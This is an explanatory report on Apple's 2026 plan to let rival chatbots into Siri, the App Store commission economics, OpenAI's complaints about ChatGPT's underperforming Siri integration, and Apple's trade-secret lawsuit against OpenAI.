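The evidence for the plan came from one news organisation, Bloomberg, and from sources whose names and positions readers didn't know. Gurman reported both the March and the May stories. Reuters and the technology sites were relaying Bloomberg's reporting, so their coverage did not independently confirm it. Reuters asked Apple for comment each time and got no immediate response.

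The messages from the test software are better evidence than the anonymous descriptions. They show that people at Apple had written text for an Extensions menu, and the change in wording between March and May suggests they were still working on it. But companies test many features they later postpone or drop. Apple had shown Siri features on stage in June 2024 and still hadn't released them.

Gurman's record on this subject was mixed. In 2024 he expected an agreement to add Gemini as an outside assistant by the end of that year, but it never appeared. AppleInsider recalled a 2025 rumour that iOS 26 would open Siri in the same way. But Bloomberg correctly reported the Google deal for Siri's underlying model in November 2025, and both companies confirmed it two months later.

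The plan also fitted what Apple was doing elsewhere. Apple had said since 2024 that it wanted to support more AI models, and it already supported coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in Xcode, its software for programmers. iOS 26.4 had just allowed chatbot apps in CarPlay, provided each developer updated its own app, and Extensions would have brought much the same approach to Siri.

The timing was less certain than the plan itself. Apple planned to announce the software on 8 June 2026 at its developer conference, but Suresh and others relayed the warning that features could change or be delayed. Tom's Guide added that Apple had spread its AI features over several updates since 2024, so Extensions might not come with the first release of iOS 27 and could arrive as late as spring 2027.

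This caution was justified, because Apple didn't announce the opening to rivals in June, as Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance* two days after the keynote. The menu itself was real, though. OpenAI's setup guide for iOS 27 directs Siri AI users to an Extensions page to turn on ChatGPT, and AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reports code for alternatives in September's test versions.

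The reports also left unclear which AI apps Apple would allow to work with Siri. Gurman, as quoted by Cult of Mac, described Siri running "any AI service via their App Store apps", but Suresh noted that Bloomberg itself had called it unclear whether Apple would accept any AI app or require specific approval. Apple already reviews every app before it enters the App Store, so this would be a second approval. If Apple required it, the company would still decide which AI providers could reach people through Siri, even though it would no longer negotiate a partnership with each one. Otherwise, a small developer's chatbot could connect on the same terms as Gemini.

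## The iPhone as a marketplace for AI: the business case and the first reactions

Apple could make money from Extensions through its share of AI subscriptions, even if it never built a good chatbot of its own. Generative AI apps had already paid it nearly $900 million in App Store fees in 2025, according to estimates by the research firm AppMagic that the Wall Street Journal reported and MacRumors relayed in *Apple Made Nearly $900 Million From Generative AI Apps Last Year* (2026). About 75% of this, or roughly $675 million, came from ChatGPT. Grok was second with 5%. Apple was on course to collect $1 billion from AI apps in 2026.

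### What one subscriber is worth

Under its standard terms, Apple keeps 30% of the subscription price during a subscriber's first year and 15% after that, and the developer receives the rest, minus taxes, according to Apple's *Auto-renewable subscriptions*. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all pay these rates, according to the AppMagic figures in Entrepreneur's *Apple Made Nearly $1 Billion Last Year From a Technology*.

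For example, if someone discovers Claude through Siri and buys a $20 monthly plan in the app, Apple would keep $72 of the $240 paid in the first year and $36 each year after. This ignores taxes and assumes that Apple applies its standard terms to apps that use Extensions.

Apple could also earn more when people switch chatbots. It counts the first year separately for each subscription group, a set of plans in which a customer can hold only one at a time. If someone in their third year of ChatGPT cancels and subscribes to Claude, a new first year begins, and Apple's income from that person doubles from $36 to $72. So a Siri that made rival chatbots easy to try could bring Apple more money even if the total number of subscribers stayed the same.

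However, Apple earns nothing when someone who already pays Anthropic on its website connects Claude to Siri. Extensions would have to produce new subscriptions or move existing ones into the App Store. To bring in another $1 billion a year, Apple would need about 14 million new subscribers in their first year of a $20-a-month plan. The $900 million of 2025 corresponds to 12.5 million such subscribers, though the real number was different because prices vary and Apple takes only 15% from long-standing customers.

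The market grew quickly but unevenly. Apple's revenue from generative AI apps rose from about $35 million in January 2025 to $101 million in August, then fell as ChatGPT downloads declined, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple made roughly $900M from generative AI apps in 2025*. An Analysis Group study found that billings for apps with consumer AI features had grown four times faster than those for other top-100 apps, PPC Land (2026) reported. Apple publicised the study in June 2026, days before its developer conference, when it had good reason to promote the App Store.

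### Paying outside the App Store

Apple's commission is less secure in the United States, where an app can send customers to its own website to pay. As of mid-November 2026, Apple charges no commission on those purchases, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). The developer must still offer Apple's in-app purchase for the same digital items.

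This rule comes from a lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. In 2021 a court ordered Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but charged a 27% commission on purchases made within seven days of tapping one. In April 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in wilful contempt of the order and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases.

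An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but overturned the complete ban on commissions. It wanted a fee "more reasonably tied to Apple’s actual costs", as quoted by the law firm FKKS. On 30 March 2026, four days after Bloomberg's report on Siri, the court refused to rehear the case. Apple was therefore planning a marketplace for AI subscriptions without knowing what commission it could charge on many of them.

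Apple still doesn't know what commission, if any, it can charge on purchases through links. In August it asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve 15%, with 10% for subscription renewals and 5% for small businesses, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple proposes commissions of up to 15% for off-App Store purchases*. Apple argued that many large developers could use links profitably at these rates, and that Epic had agreed to higher ones for Google's app store. Epic says Apple's own numbers support a fee of zero, according to Indie Tooling.

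The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding on 11 January 2027. The justices will consider whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for conduct that violates the spirit of an order but is never mentioned in its text. In this case, the conduct was charging a commission. Thirty-two states, Washington, D.C., Spotify and Microsoft have backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). Microsoft makes Copilot, one of the chatbots that the press named as candidates for Siri.

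In the European Union, Apple has charged 26% on in-app purchases since 1 October 2026, and 15% on subscriptions after their first year (Apple, 2026). Larger developers pay 15% when they link to the web. The table applies these rates to the same $240-a-year plan, excluding taxes and exchange rates.

| How the customer pays | Apple's share in the first year | Apple's share in each later year |
|---|---|---|
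| US, in the app | $72 | $36 |
| US, through a link, current rule | $0 | $0 |
| US, through a link, Apple's proposed rates | $36 | $24 |
| EU, in the app | $62.40 | $36 |

An AI company wouldn't save the full $72 by sending an American customer to its website. It would have to pay for card processing and run its own checkout, as eWeek's *Apple Wants Up to 15% of External App Purchases* notes. Some customers would also give up before they finished paying. Still, a company with a well-known brand and an existing billing system could probably keep most of that money, so the AI companies that sell the most subscriptions are also best able to avoid Apple's commission.

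### Another Safari deal?

Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. The newsletter Memorandum called the distribution of AI models "the next version of that arrangement", because Apple controls the devices people would use them on. It cited an estimate that Google paid $26.3 billion for default positions of all kinds in 2021, of which some analysts thought $18 billion to $19 billion went to Apple. Google paid Apple roughly $20 billion in 2022.

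To match that, Apple would need about 278 million first-year subscribers, earning $72 from each. That is 22 times the 12.5 million that its 2025 AI fees correspond to. Apple has about 2.5 billion devices in active use, so that would be one paid chatbot plan for every nine devices, and many people own several devices. Once those subscribers passed their first year, Apple would need twice as many to earn the same amount.

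The two arrangements also work differently. Google pays to be the default search engine, the one people get unless they change a setting. Under Extensions, users would install a chatbot and ask for it by name, so Apple would have no comparable default to sell. ChatGPT's place as the only outside assistant was closer to the Safari deal, but Apple reportedly took no cash from OpenAI for it. Apple might someday charge an AI company to be the first choice in Writing Tools or in the App Store's new section, but that would be a different business from the one Bloomberg described.

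So the comparison with Safari is mainly useful for limiting expectations. An extra few hundred million dollars a year would be welcome, and Apple would have few costs, but it wouldn't replace the search payments.

### Selling phones and spreading the risk

Apple could gain more from extra iPhone sales than from commissions. An $800 phone brings in as much revenue as the first-year commission on eleven chatbot subscriptions, although Apple has to pay to build the phone. If some customers were considering an Android phone because Siri was weak, offering Claude or Gemini inside Siri might persuade them to stay with the iPhone.

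Apple would also avoid some of the cost and risk of competing in AI. One of the most popular reader comments on MacRumors' report called the plan "the perfect setup", because the big AI companies would spend heavily fighting each other and Apple could adopt the winner cheaply. PED30's *I think this Siri app could easily become* quotes a similar point from The Wall Street Journal, which described Apple's AI revenue as "reassuring investors wary of rivals’ sky-high spending".

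Apple would also become less dependent on OpenAI. If OpenAI raised its prices, fell behind or went out of business, Siri users could use other chatbots. But Apple would still depend on the Google technology underneath Siri, which mattered more because Siri would handle most requests without passing them to an outside chatbot.

### What Google, Anthropic and smaller companies stood to gain

The plan would let Google show its name to Siri users, who wouldn't see it on answers from Siri's underlying model. Google could also build a relationship with people who chose Gemini and sell them a paid plan.

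Google would also have something to lose, because people might use Siri to ask Claude or ChatGPT some of the questions they now type into Safari, where Google shows them ads. Staying out of Extensions wouldn't prevent this, since Google's rivals could still join, and it would leave Gemini off the menu.

Anthropic probably had more to gain, because Claude had far fewer paying customers on the iPhone than ChatGPT. AppMagic's figures imply that all apps other than ChatGPT and Grok generated only about 20% of Apple's AI fees, or $180 million. That corresponds to 2.5 million first-year subscribers at $20 a month, split among Claude, Gemini and the rest. A listing in Apple's settings, beside a download link, would show Claude to iPhone owners who had never looked for it.

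Apple had reportedly decided against using Anthropic's model to power Siri because Anthropic wanted billions of dollars a year. Under Extensions, Claude would still reach Siri's users, and Apple would owe Anthropic nothing. Anthropic would presumably also pay for the computing power used to answer every request, including those from people who never subscribed. OpenAI had accepted much the same terms in 2024, but at that time it had no competitors inside Siri.

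An open system would at least give smaller companies a way into Siri, since they could hardly expect to negotiate a partnership like OpenAI's. They would also pay less at first. Apple's *App Store Small Business Program* sets the commission at 15% for developers with no more than $1 million in annual proceeds, counted after Apple's cut. At that rate, a developer keeps $204 a year from each $20 monthly plan, so a chatbot would reach the limit with about 4,900 subscribers, which isn't many for a business with large computing bills.

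All the chatbots would depend on Apple for placement. Apple would design the settings menu and the new App Store section, and could decide which chatbots appeared first, while competing with them through its own Siri app. Even a neutral list tends to favour familiar names, which would help ChatGPT and Gemini more than a start-up.

Apple would handle much of the customer relationship too. People who subscribe in an app pay Apple, and they change or cancel their plans in their App Store settings. A chatbot company could still ask them to sign in, then offer a saved history or features that make it harder to leave. But if customers asked all their questions through Siri, they might come to think of the chatbot as one of Siri's functions, and would lose little by switching to another.

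Google and Anthropic are not known to have commented publicly on the plan in March, April or May 2026. Elon Musk had shown the clearest interest. He had already said he wanted Grok on the iPhone alongside ChatGPT, and his company had sued Apple and OpenAI over the ChatGPT integration. Most other AI companies hadn't complained about ChatGPT's position, according to MacRumors. They may have been negotiating privately, or they may not have thought a place in Siri was worth a dispute.

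### Strategy, failure or not much at all?

Ben Thompson made the most developed argument for the plan in *Apple’s 50 Years of Integration*, published in his business newsletter Stratechery five days after Bloomberg's report. He wrote that Apple "faces no competition when it comes to integrating hardware and software". RDCO's *Apple’s 50 Years of Integration* (2026), a summary of the essay, explains that Extensions would turn chatbots into interchangeable add-ons while Apple kept control of the device they run on. Customers would still need a phone, but a chatbot's maker would have little bargaining power with Apple if other chatbots were just as good.

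Thompson had wanted something like this for some time. In a 2025 essay quoted by iPhoneBlog's *Apple and the Ghosts of Companies Past*, he argued that if the iPhone were a truly open AI platform, "the fact that Siri stinks wouldn’t matter", because everyone would be running another company's model. Extensions was narrower. It would let people consult another model through Siri, but Apple's software would still receive the request first and carry out most tasks on the phone.

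If ChatGPT produces three quarters of Apple's AI fees, as AppMagic's figures indicate, customers evidently don't regard chatbots as interchangeable. Apple would have less power over a company whose app so many iPhone owners want than over a dozen companies with similar apps. This could change if Siri made chatbots easier to compare, but Apple couldn't count on that.

Thompson also saw a longer-term danger for Apple. If people began choosing devices for their AI, Apple's skill at combining hardware and software would matter less. OpenAI was developing devices with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Thompson still expected Apple to hold its position, because the smartphone remained the best device for AI, Apple's chips were the best at running models on the device, and Apple could always integrate outside AI more deeply. The last reason gives Extensions some value as insurance against this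 danger, even if it earned little.

Other commentators saw the plan as a consequence of Apple's failures. Ed Hardy of Cult of Mac wrote that Apple had struggled with its own AI but "seems to be turning a limitation into an advantage". The Apple blog PED30 was harsher, and headlined its item on the Journal's story "Even with a brain-dead Siri, AI has become a cash cow for Apple".

There is a lot of truth in this, but Extensions is weak evidence for it. Craig Federighi had said in June 2024 that Apple intended to support other chatbots, nine months before the company admitted that the new Siri was late. The agreement with Google is much better evidence that Apple's own models had fallen short, because Apple had promised to run the new Siri on those models. Even a company with an excellent assistant could have reasons to let in others, just as Apple sells apps that compete with its own.

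In *Now Apple Plans to Open Up Siri to Third-Party AI*, Paul Thurrott wrote that the plan made sense because Apple could charge chatbot makers "garbage fees" on the subscriptions they sold. But his complaint applies to the App Store as a whole, since Apple already took the same share when people subscribed in the ChatGPT app. Extensions would give Apple more opportunities to sell those subscriptions.

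Most people might well not notice the change. Someone who likes Claude can already open its app, which has their conversation history, files and settings, and going through Siri saves only a tap or two. In one of MacRumors' top-rated comments, a reader about to turn 81 who had worked with computers since the mid-1970s said they had never needed any of "this stuff".

The evidence on usage mostly supports this view. People reportedly used the free version of ChatGPT in Apple's software less than expected, but ChatGPT's own app was popular enough to bring Apple hundreds of millions of dollars. When Apple's AI revenue fell in late 2025, 9to5Mac linked the decline to fewer downloads of the ChatGPT app, although ChatGPT was available in Siri throughout.

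These figures cover only revenue from subscribers, although many people use chatbots for free, and they don't show how many subscriptions began with a question to Siri. The old Siri was also a poor place to discover a chatbot, since Apple shipped the ChatGPT integration switched off. Extensions might do better with a Siri app that people opened often. But the ChatGPT integration was the best available test, and its results gave Apple's new partners little reason to expect a rush of customers.

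### What investors made of it

Share prices don't reliably show what investors thought of the plan. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed down 3.4% at $280.92 on 26 March, the day of Bloomberg's first report, while Apple's were roughly steady at $252.89. TechRepublic's *iPhone's Next Upgrade* (2026) called this an "immediate ripple effect" of the Siri news.

That explanation is doubtful. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 2.38% that day as oil prices surged and investors worried about the war with Iran, according to *Stock Market Today, March 26* (The Motley Fool, 2026). Alphabet and Meta were also hurt by a court ruling that found them negligent in a social media addiction case. Alphabet was already down 2% at 16:47 UTC, according to *Chart Alert* (Vawda, 2026), which explained the fall without mentioning Siri.

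It would also have been a strange reaction to the news, because Bloomberg had just reported that Gemini would get a place in Siri that it didn't have before. Investors might have worried that more chatbots on the iPhone would take traffic from Google's search engine, but the effect of such a worry is hard to separate from everything else that happened that day. Technology shares kept falling on 27 March, when the Nasdaq 100 lost another 1.9% and ended more than 11% below its October peak, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Keeps Falling* (2026).

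Apple's shares closed at $307.40 on 5 June, the last trading day before the developer conference, according to PhoneArena (2026). That was about 22% higher than on the day of the first Siri report. By then investors were looking forward to the whole rebuilt Siri, so the rise is weak evidence of how much they valued the chance to use Claude or Gemini through it.

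## OpenAI's complaint and the break with Apple, May to December 2026

Nine days after reporting that Apple would open its writing and image tools to rival chatbots, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was preparing possible legal action over ChatGPT's existing place in Apple's software. OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside firm on "a range of options" and might send Apple a notice alleging breach of contract without filing a full lawsuit at first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026). Bloomberg's sources were again anonymous.

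OpenAI hadn't made a final decision on legal action and still hoped to resolve the dispute out of court, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI preparing 'legal action' against Apple over Siri partnership*. RTTNews' *OpenAI Considers Legal Action Against Apple Over ChatGPT Launch* added that any legal steps would probably wait until OpenAI's current court case with Elon Musk ended. Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI may take legal action against Apple over Siri's ChatGPT integration*, quotes the New York Times' view that the threat could be "a bargaining chip". That is plausible because OpenAI had been trying to renegotiate the deal and the talks had stalled.

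### What OpenAI thought it was getting

OpenAI had believed that ChatGPT subscriptions through the iPhone's Settings app could bring in billions of dollars a year. An unnamed OpenAI executive told Bloomberg that the deal had "sounded amazing" as a way to acquire "a giant number of customers". But the revenue hadn't come close to what OpenAI expected.

Apple seems to have encouraged this hope. According to MacRumors, it described the deal as an opportunity on the scale of its agreement with Google over search in Safari. Taken literally, the comparison was never realistic. OpenAI receives $168 of the $240 that a customer pays for the first year of a $20-a-month plan. It would need about 12 million such customers to earn $2 billion, the minimum that would count as "billions", and 119 million to earn the roughly $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple.

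OpenAI also expected Apple to build ChatGPT into more of its apps and feature it prominently in Siri. It thought Apple had done too little to advertise the integration. The executive said OpenAI had done all it could on the product, while Apple hadn't "even made an honest effort".

The plan to let Claude and Gemini into Siri was reportedly not among OpenAI's grievances. The executive said the partnership was never meant to be exclusive. MacRumors wrote that Extensions might promote ChatGPT better than the existing integration did.

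OpenAI had nevertheless cared about competition inside Siri. It had asked for two years of exclusivity and Apple had refused, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026), which summarises a later Financial Times story. OpenAI also worried that Apple would move quickly to another AI partner. It probably did not welcome the rivals, but it had no contractual right to exclusivity.

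Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI hadn't wanted to work with Apple on the models for the new Siri because it was disappointed by the first deal. The executive said that Apple had enough market power to "dictate terms", and that trusting it once had gone badly.

This is OpenAI's account, and the company had some reason to say it never wanted a contract that went to Google. Apple said in January that it had picked Google's technology after careful evaluation. But OpenAI did have good reasons to stay out. It would have been helping Apple build a Siri that relied less on ChatGPT, and it was planning its own devices to compete with Apple's.

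### The trouble with a breach-of-contract claim

To win a claim for breach of contract, OpenAI would have to show that Apple had promised something and failed to deliver it. OpenAI's hopes for subscriptions wouldn't be enough by themselves. The companies haven't published their agreement, so outsiders can't check what Apple promised.

The executive's own account makes part of the claim look weak. The executive recalled that when the companies made the deal, Apple wouldn't reveal exactly what the product would be and told OpenAI to "take a leap of faith". If Apple refused to describe the integration, it is hard to see how it could have promised a particular button or place in Siri.

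The complaint about "an honest effort" might have a better chance. Contracts sometimes require a company to make reasonable efforts to promote or support a product, and OpenAI could argue that Apple fell short of such a duty. The argument would depend on the contract's wording and on evidence of what Apple's staff did after the launch.

Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly mulls taking Apple to court over ChatGPT’s Siri integration* (2026), doubted that OpenAI would have much leverage once it looked closely at the terms. He thought Apple had probably never intended to promote ChatGPT, because "that simply isn't what Apple does with third parties". Enderle presumably hadn't seen the contract either, but his point about Apple's habits is fair. In 2024, OpenAI could have asked Apple to commit to specific promotion, but the executive's account suggests that it relied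 on trust instead.

Holger Mueller of Constellation Research called OpenAI the latest of many partners that had hoped to grow with Apple and been disappointed. SiliconANGLE's examples include Google, whose maps Apple replaced on the iPhone with its own, much worse maps, and Spotify, which complained for years that Apple used the App Store to favour Apple Music. The European Commission eventually fined Apple €1.8 billion over Spotify's complaint. Because that penalty came from a regulator, it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's contract claim would have fared.

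Apple took a commission on ChatGPT subscriptions, so it had little reason to hide ChatGPT. But it earned the same share when people subscribed in the ChatGPT app, which left it little reason to steer them to ChatGPT through Siri.

### Apple's grievances

Apple reportedly had its own concerns about how OpenAI handled privacy and about its move into hardware, according to RTTNews. Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, was leading OpenAI's work on new devices, and OpenAI had hired more than 40 Apple engineers, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Believes Apple Hasn't Made An Honest Effort To Integrate ChatGPT*. Bloomberg reported that Apple executives "have been fuming for more than a year" about the recruiting.

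If that is right, the anger began by spring 2025, within about five months of the integration's release. Apple would then have been less keen to promote ChatGPT just when OpenAI most wanted help. Doubts about privacy might also explain why Apple put a switch and a permission prompt between its customers and OpenAI. However, Apple had designed both before the reported quarrel over recruiting and presented them in 2024 as ordinary privacy protections.

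### Why so few people used it

OpenAI blamed the way Apple had built ChatGPT into Siri. One complaint was that users had to say or type "ChatGPT" to get an answer from it. Siri could also offer ChatGPT unprompted, as OpenAI's help page confirms, so MacRumors overstates the restriction by presenting it as a firm requirement.

Nusca happened to test this the day after Bloomberg's report. He asked Siri whether OpenAI had ever sued Apple, and Siri passed the question to ChatGPT, which replied that OpenAI had not. Android Authority's *Apple’s ChatGPT deal might be getting messy just as Gemini moves in* (2026) more accurately reports that people *often* need to ask for ChatGPT explicitly. That could still discourage them from using it through Siri, because someone who can't predict when Siri will offer ChatGPT has to remember to name it, and could just as easily open the ChatGPT app.

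ChatGPT's answers in Siri's window also contained less information than those in its own app, and OpenAI considered them "subpar", according to Wccftech. A short answer is fine for someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg, but much less useful to someone planning a trip or revising an essay, who will probably want details and ask several follow-up questions. People with such tasks are also the most likely to pay for ChatGPT.

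Siri could be slow as well. When the Apple analyst Gene Munster tested Siri in June 2025, adding ChatGPT improved the results but took 5 to 10 seconds on average, according to MacDailyNews' *Gene Munster's grades* (2025). This was only one test, and ChatGPT's own app also takes time to answer, but Siri had to interpret the request and often ask permission before ChatGPT could start.

The main alternative explanation is that people preferred the ChatGPT app. According to Android Authority, OpenAI's studies found that Apple customers were far more likely to use the app than the built-in version. The app gave longer answers, kept a full history and included all of ChatGPT's features, and many people had used it before the integration existed. Siri would have had to be noticeably more convenient to change their habits.

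Apple could still be at fault despite this finding, since people may have preferred the app because ChatGPT worked badly in Siri. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to know how many people tried the integration and gave up, and how many never tried it. If most people never switched it on, the setup or the lack of promotion was probably to blame. If many switched it on and then went back to the app, the short or slow answers would be a more likely cause.

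App Store revenue shows that OpenAI had no general difficulty selling to iPhone owners. Apple earned an estimated $675 million in fees from ChatGPT in 2025. Because Apple keeps at most 30% of sales, this implies that customers spent at least $2.25 billion on subscriptions through the App Store, but apparently very little of that came from Siri.

Low use and low sales also had partly different causes. Apple's privacy terms kept people without a ChatGPT account anonymous, so OpenAI couldn't email them an offer or see which features they might pay for, and so even heavy use through Siri might have led to few subscriptions.

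### What OpenAI told the court in September

OpenAI stated its disappointment with the Siri integration in a filing on 23 September 2026, in the antitrust case that Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, had brought over the Siri deal. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’* quotes OpenAI as writing that by the time xAI sued in August 2025, "it was clear that Apple's integration of ChatGPT was dramatically underperforming". OpenAI also called the integration "persistently underperforming" in the filing, as quoted in MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026).

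In January 2025, a month after the integration launched, OpenAI thought it was off to a slow start and lowered its forecast of how many additional weekly users it would attract. 华侨网's *OpenAI：严重不及预期，对苹果失望* (2026), a close Chinese account of the Financial Times story, notes that OpenAI blamed the low use partly on the default setting, which left ChatGPT off until people turned it on through several steps.

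The early date supports this explanation. Apple's later failures to promote ChatGPT can't explain a poor first month, but a feature that people must find in Settings might well start slowly. Limited availability would have hurt too, but widening it evidently wasn't enough. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the European Union in April 2025, and by that summer OpenAI regarded the integration as a clear failure.

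OpenAI also wrote that Apple Intelligence "saw minimal usage", according to TechRadar. If people hardly used any of Apple's AI features, giving ChatGPT a better button would have had a limited effect. Apple had spent months advertising a more capable Siri that it didn't release, so many customers may have tried Apple Intelligence once and found little reason to use it again.

凤凰网 reported that OpenAI told the court its overall market share had fallen as Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok won users. Some of the people who ignored ChatGPT in Siri may have preferred another chatbot.

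The public version of the filing contains no usage figures that would settle the matter, because OpenAI's key numbers are blacked out, according to Homola's *Propadák jako alibi?* (2026). Readers can see that OpenAI lowered its forecast, but not what it had forecast or how many people used the integration. InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026) reports that some details of talks between Apple and OpenAI in March 2026 are also redacted. These talks could be the attempts to renegotiate that Bloomberg described in May, although the redactions make it hard to tell.

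Homola's question is a good one, because OpenAI had something to gain from describing the deal as a failure. Musk's side argued that the integration gave ChatGPT an unfair advantage, and the less people used it, the weaker that argument became. A year earlier, OpenAI had relied in court on some of the same restrictions that it resented as Apple's partner. It argued that the integration was optional and available only on the latest iPhones, according to *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025.

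This is a reason to be cautious about words like "dramatically", but the basic claim is probably true. OpenAI lowered its forecast seven months before it had xAI's lawsuit to defend against. Its executive had also complained to Bloomberg in May about the poor results, when the aim was to get more out of Apple. It would be odd for OpenAI to tell the same story in both settings if the integration had been a success.

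OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued Apple over the Siri deal or sent it a breach-of-contract notice. The Next Web reported in May that OpenAI had filed no lawsuit. On 24 September, AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) still said only that OpenAI had "considered" a lawsuit, and noted that its complaints had now appeared in a filing in someone else's case. The absence of a notice is less certain, because one could have remained private.

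### Apple sues over trade secrets

Apple had already sued OpenAI over a separate issue on 10 July in federal court in the Northern District of California, accusing it of stealing trade secrets to build its own hardware, according to CBS News' *Apple sues OpenAI, accusing ChatGPT maker of stealing trade secrets*. A trade secret is confidential information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as the design of an unreleased product.

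Apple also sued OpenAI's hardware unit, io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan, by then OpenAI's chief hardware officer, had spent 24 years at Apple and helped design the iPhone, iPod and Apple Watch. Liu, an electrical engineer, had left Apple in January 2026. Apple alleged a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", as quoted in ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026).

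Apple alleged that a former employee who joined OpenAI had exploited a security bug, that job candidates had been encouraged to bring Apple's proprietary hardware to interviews, and that OpenAI's leaders had let such conduct become normal (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple, publishing private emails to counter trade-secret claims*).

The case grew out of OpenAI's recruiting and hardware plans, which had reportedly angered Apple for more than a year, and doesn't directly concern ChatGPT's place in Siri. OpenAI had described what it was building only as a new way of interacting with AI that went beyond "traditional products and interfaces".

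On 3 August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order would bar OpenAI and the two former employees from acquiring, using or disclosing Apple's confidential information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Apple argued that if its secrets became part of OpenAI's products, it might have to compete "against its own trade secret technologies".

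### OpenAI publishes the messages

OpenAI replied the same day with a blog post, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), which called the lawsuit "careless, aggressive and oddly personal". OpenAI wrote that it did not have or want Apple's trade secrets, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. It also published emails and text messages, which support some of its points better than others.

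The emails concern Apple's claim that it had contacted OpenAI in February and received no answer. On 23 February Gabriel Gross, an outside lawyer for Apple, emailed OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, with a subject line about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. Minutes later Gross emailed again to thank Chang for a phone call. Chang told Apple that there had been no call. Gross explained the next day that he had meant the second email for a former Apple employee named Wang.

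OpenAI is therefore right that the call never happened, and Apple's lawyer had made an embarrassing mistake. But Gross said he had sent only the second email in error, so OpenAI had at least a general warning almost five months before the lawsuit. OpenAI responds that Apple never raised the specific allegations and said it was "resolving any issues". In Gross's email, those words describe Wang's offer to cooperate with Apple. They don't rule out further complaints against OpenAI.

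The text messages help OpenAI more. They date from 22 January, Liu's last day at Apple, to early March, and show Apple employees asking him for help finding files and for answers to technical questions after he had left. Liu let a former colleague keep using his iCloud account for more than a week to copy material that Apple's team needed. In March another participant called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave the conversation.

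OpenAI argued that Apple often fails to cut off access when employees leave, so they can end up with unwanted access to files. The messages make this believable in Liu's case. They also show how casually Apple's staff treated information the company now calls secret. But OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and they mostly concern help Liu gave Apple. They don't show whether he used Apple's information at OpenAI, and they don't rebut the allegations about job interviews.

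### The court steps in, October 2026

On 13 October the judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents on a faster schedule and called Apple's worries about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. He had also said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction Apple wanted, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026).

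OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continued. It also agreed to collect forensic images (complete copies of a device's data) from 14 employees' devices, as reported by Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. The agreement doesn't establish that OpenAI had the secrets, although AppleInsider's headline suggested that it had "seemingly" admitted to having them. A company can promise not to use something it says it doesn't have, and OpenAI had good reason to do so because the judge was likely to impose an order anyway.

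The judge's remark supports Apple more strongly than the agreement does. To get a preliminary injunction, a company normally must show, among other things, that it is likely to win on at least part of its case. But the judge was reacting to early evidence, before a trial and before anyone had examined the 14 employees' devices.

On 14 October OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple, alleging that a former OpenAI employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked the judge for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. These would concern the files, so they wouldn't revive its complaint about Siri.

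OpenAI had an obvious tactical reason to make this claim the day after the judge's order, but the claim could still be true. Even then, it wouldn't excuse OpenAI. Both companies hire from the same small group of specialists, and each could have received the other's files. On 23 October OpenAI still said it knew of no evidence that Apple's complaint had merit, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). The forensic inspection could test that position far better than blog posts can, by showing whether Apple's files reached the devices and whether anyone opened them.

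In late September, more than two months after Apple sued, iPhone owners could still send ChatGPT questions through Siri or use it as a writing aid, 华侨网 reported. Apple has kept working with a partner through a bitter dispute before. It pushed Google's maps aside when the two companies became rivals in smartphones, yet Google still pays to be Safari's default search engine and now supplies technology for Siri itself.

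## Was ChatGPT's place exclusive? The court case and the regulators

Apple and OpenAI were co-defendants in a lawsuit over the Siri deal during most of their quarrel. Two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X Corp. and the chatbot maker xAI (now SpaceXAI), sued them in Fort Worth, Texas, on 25 August 2025. Musk's companies wanted billions of dollars in damages and a court order to end what they called an "anticompetitive scheme".

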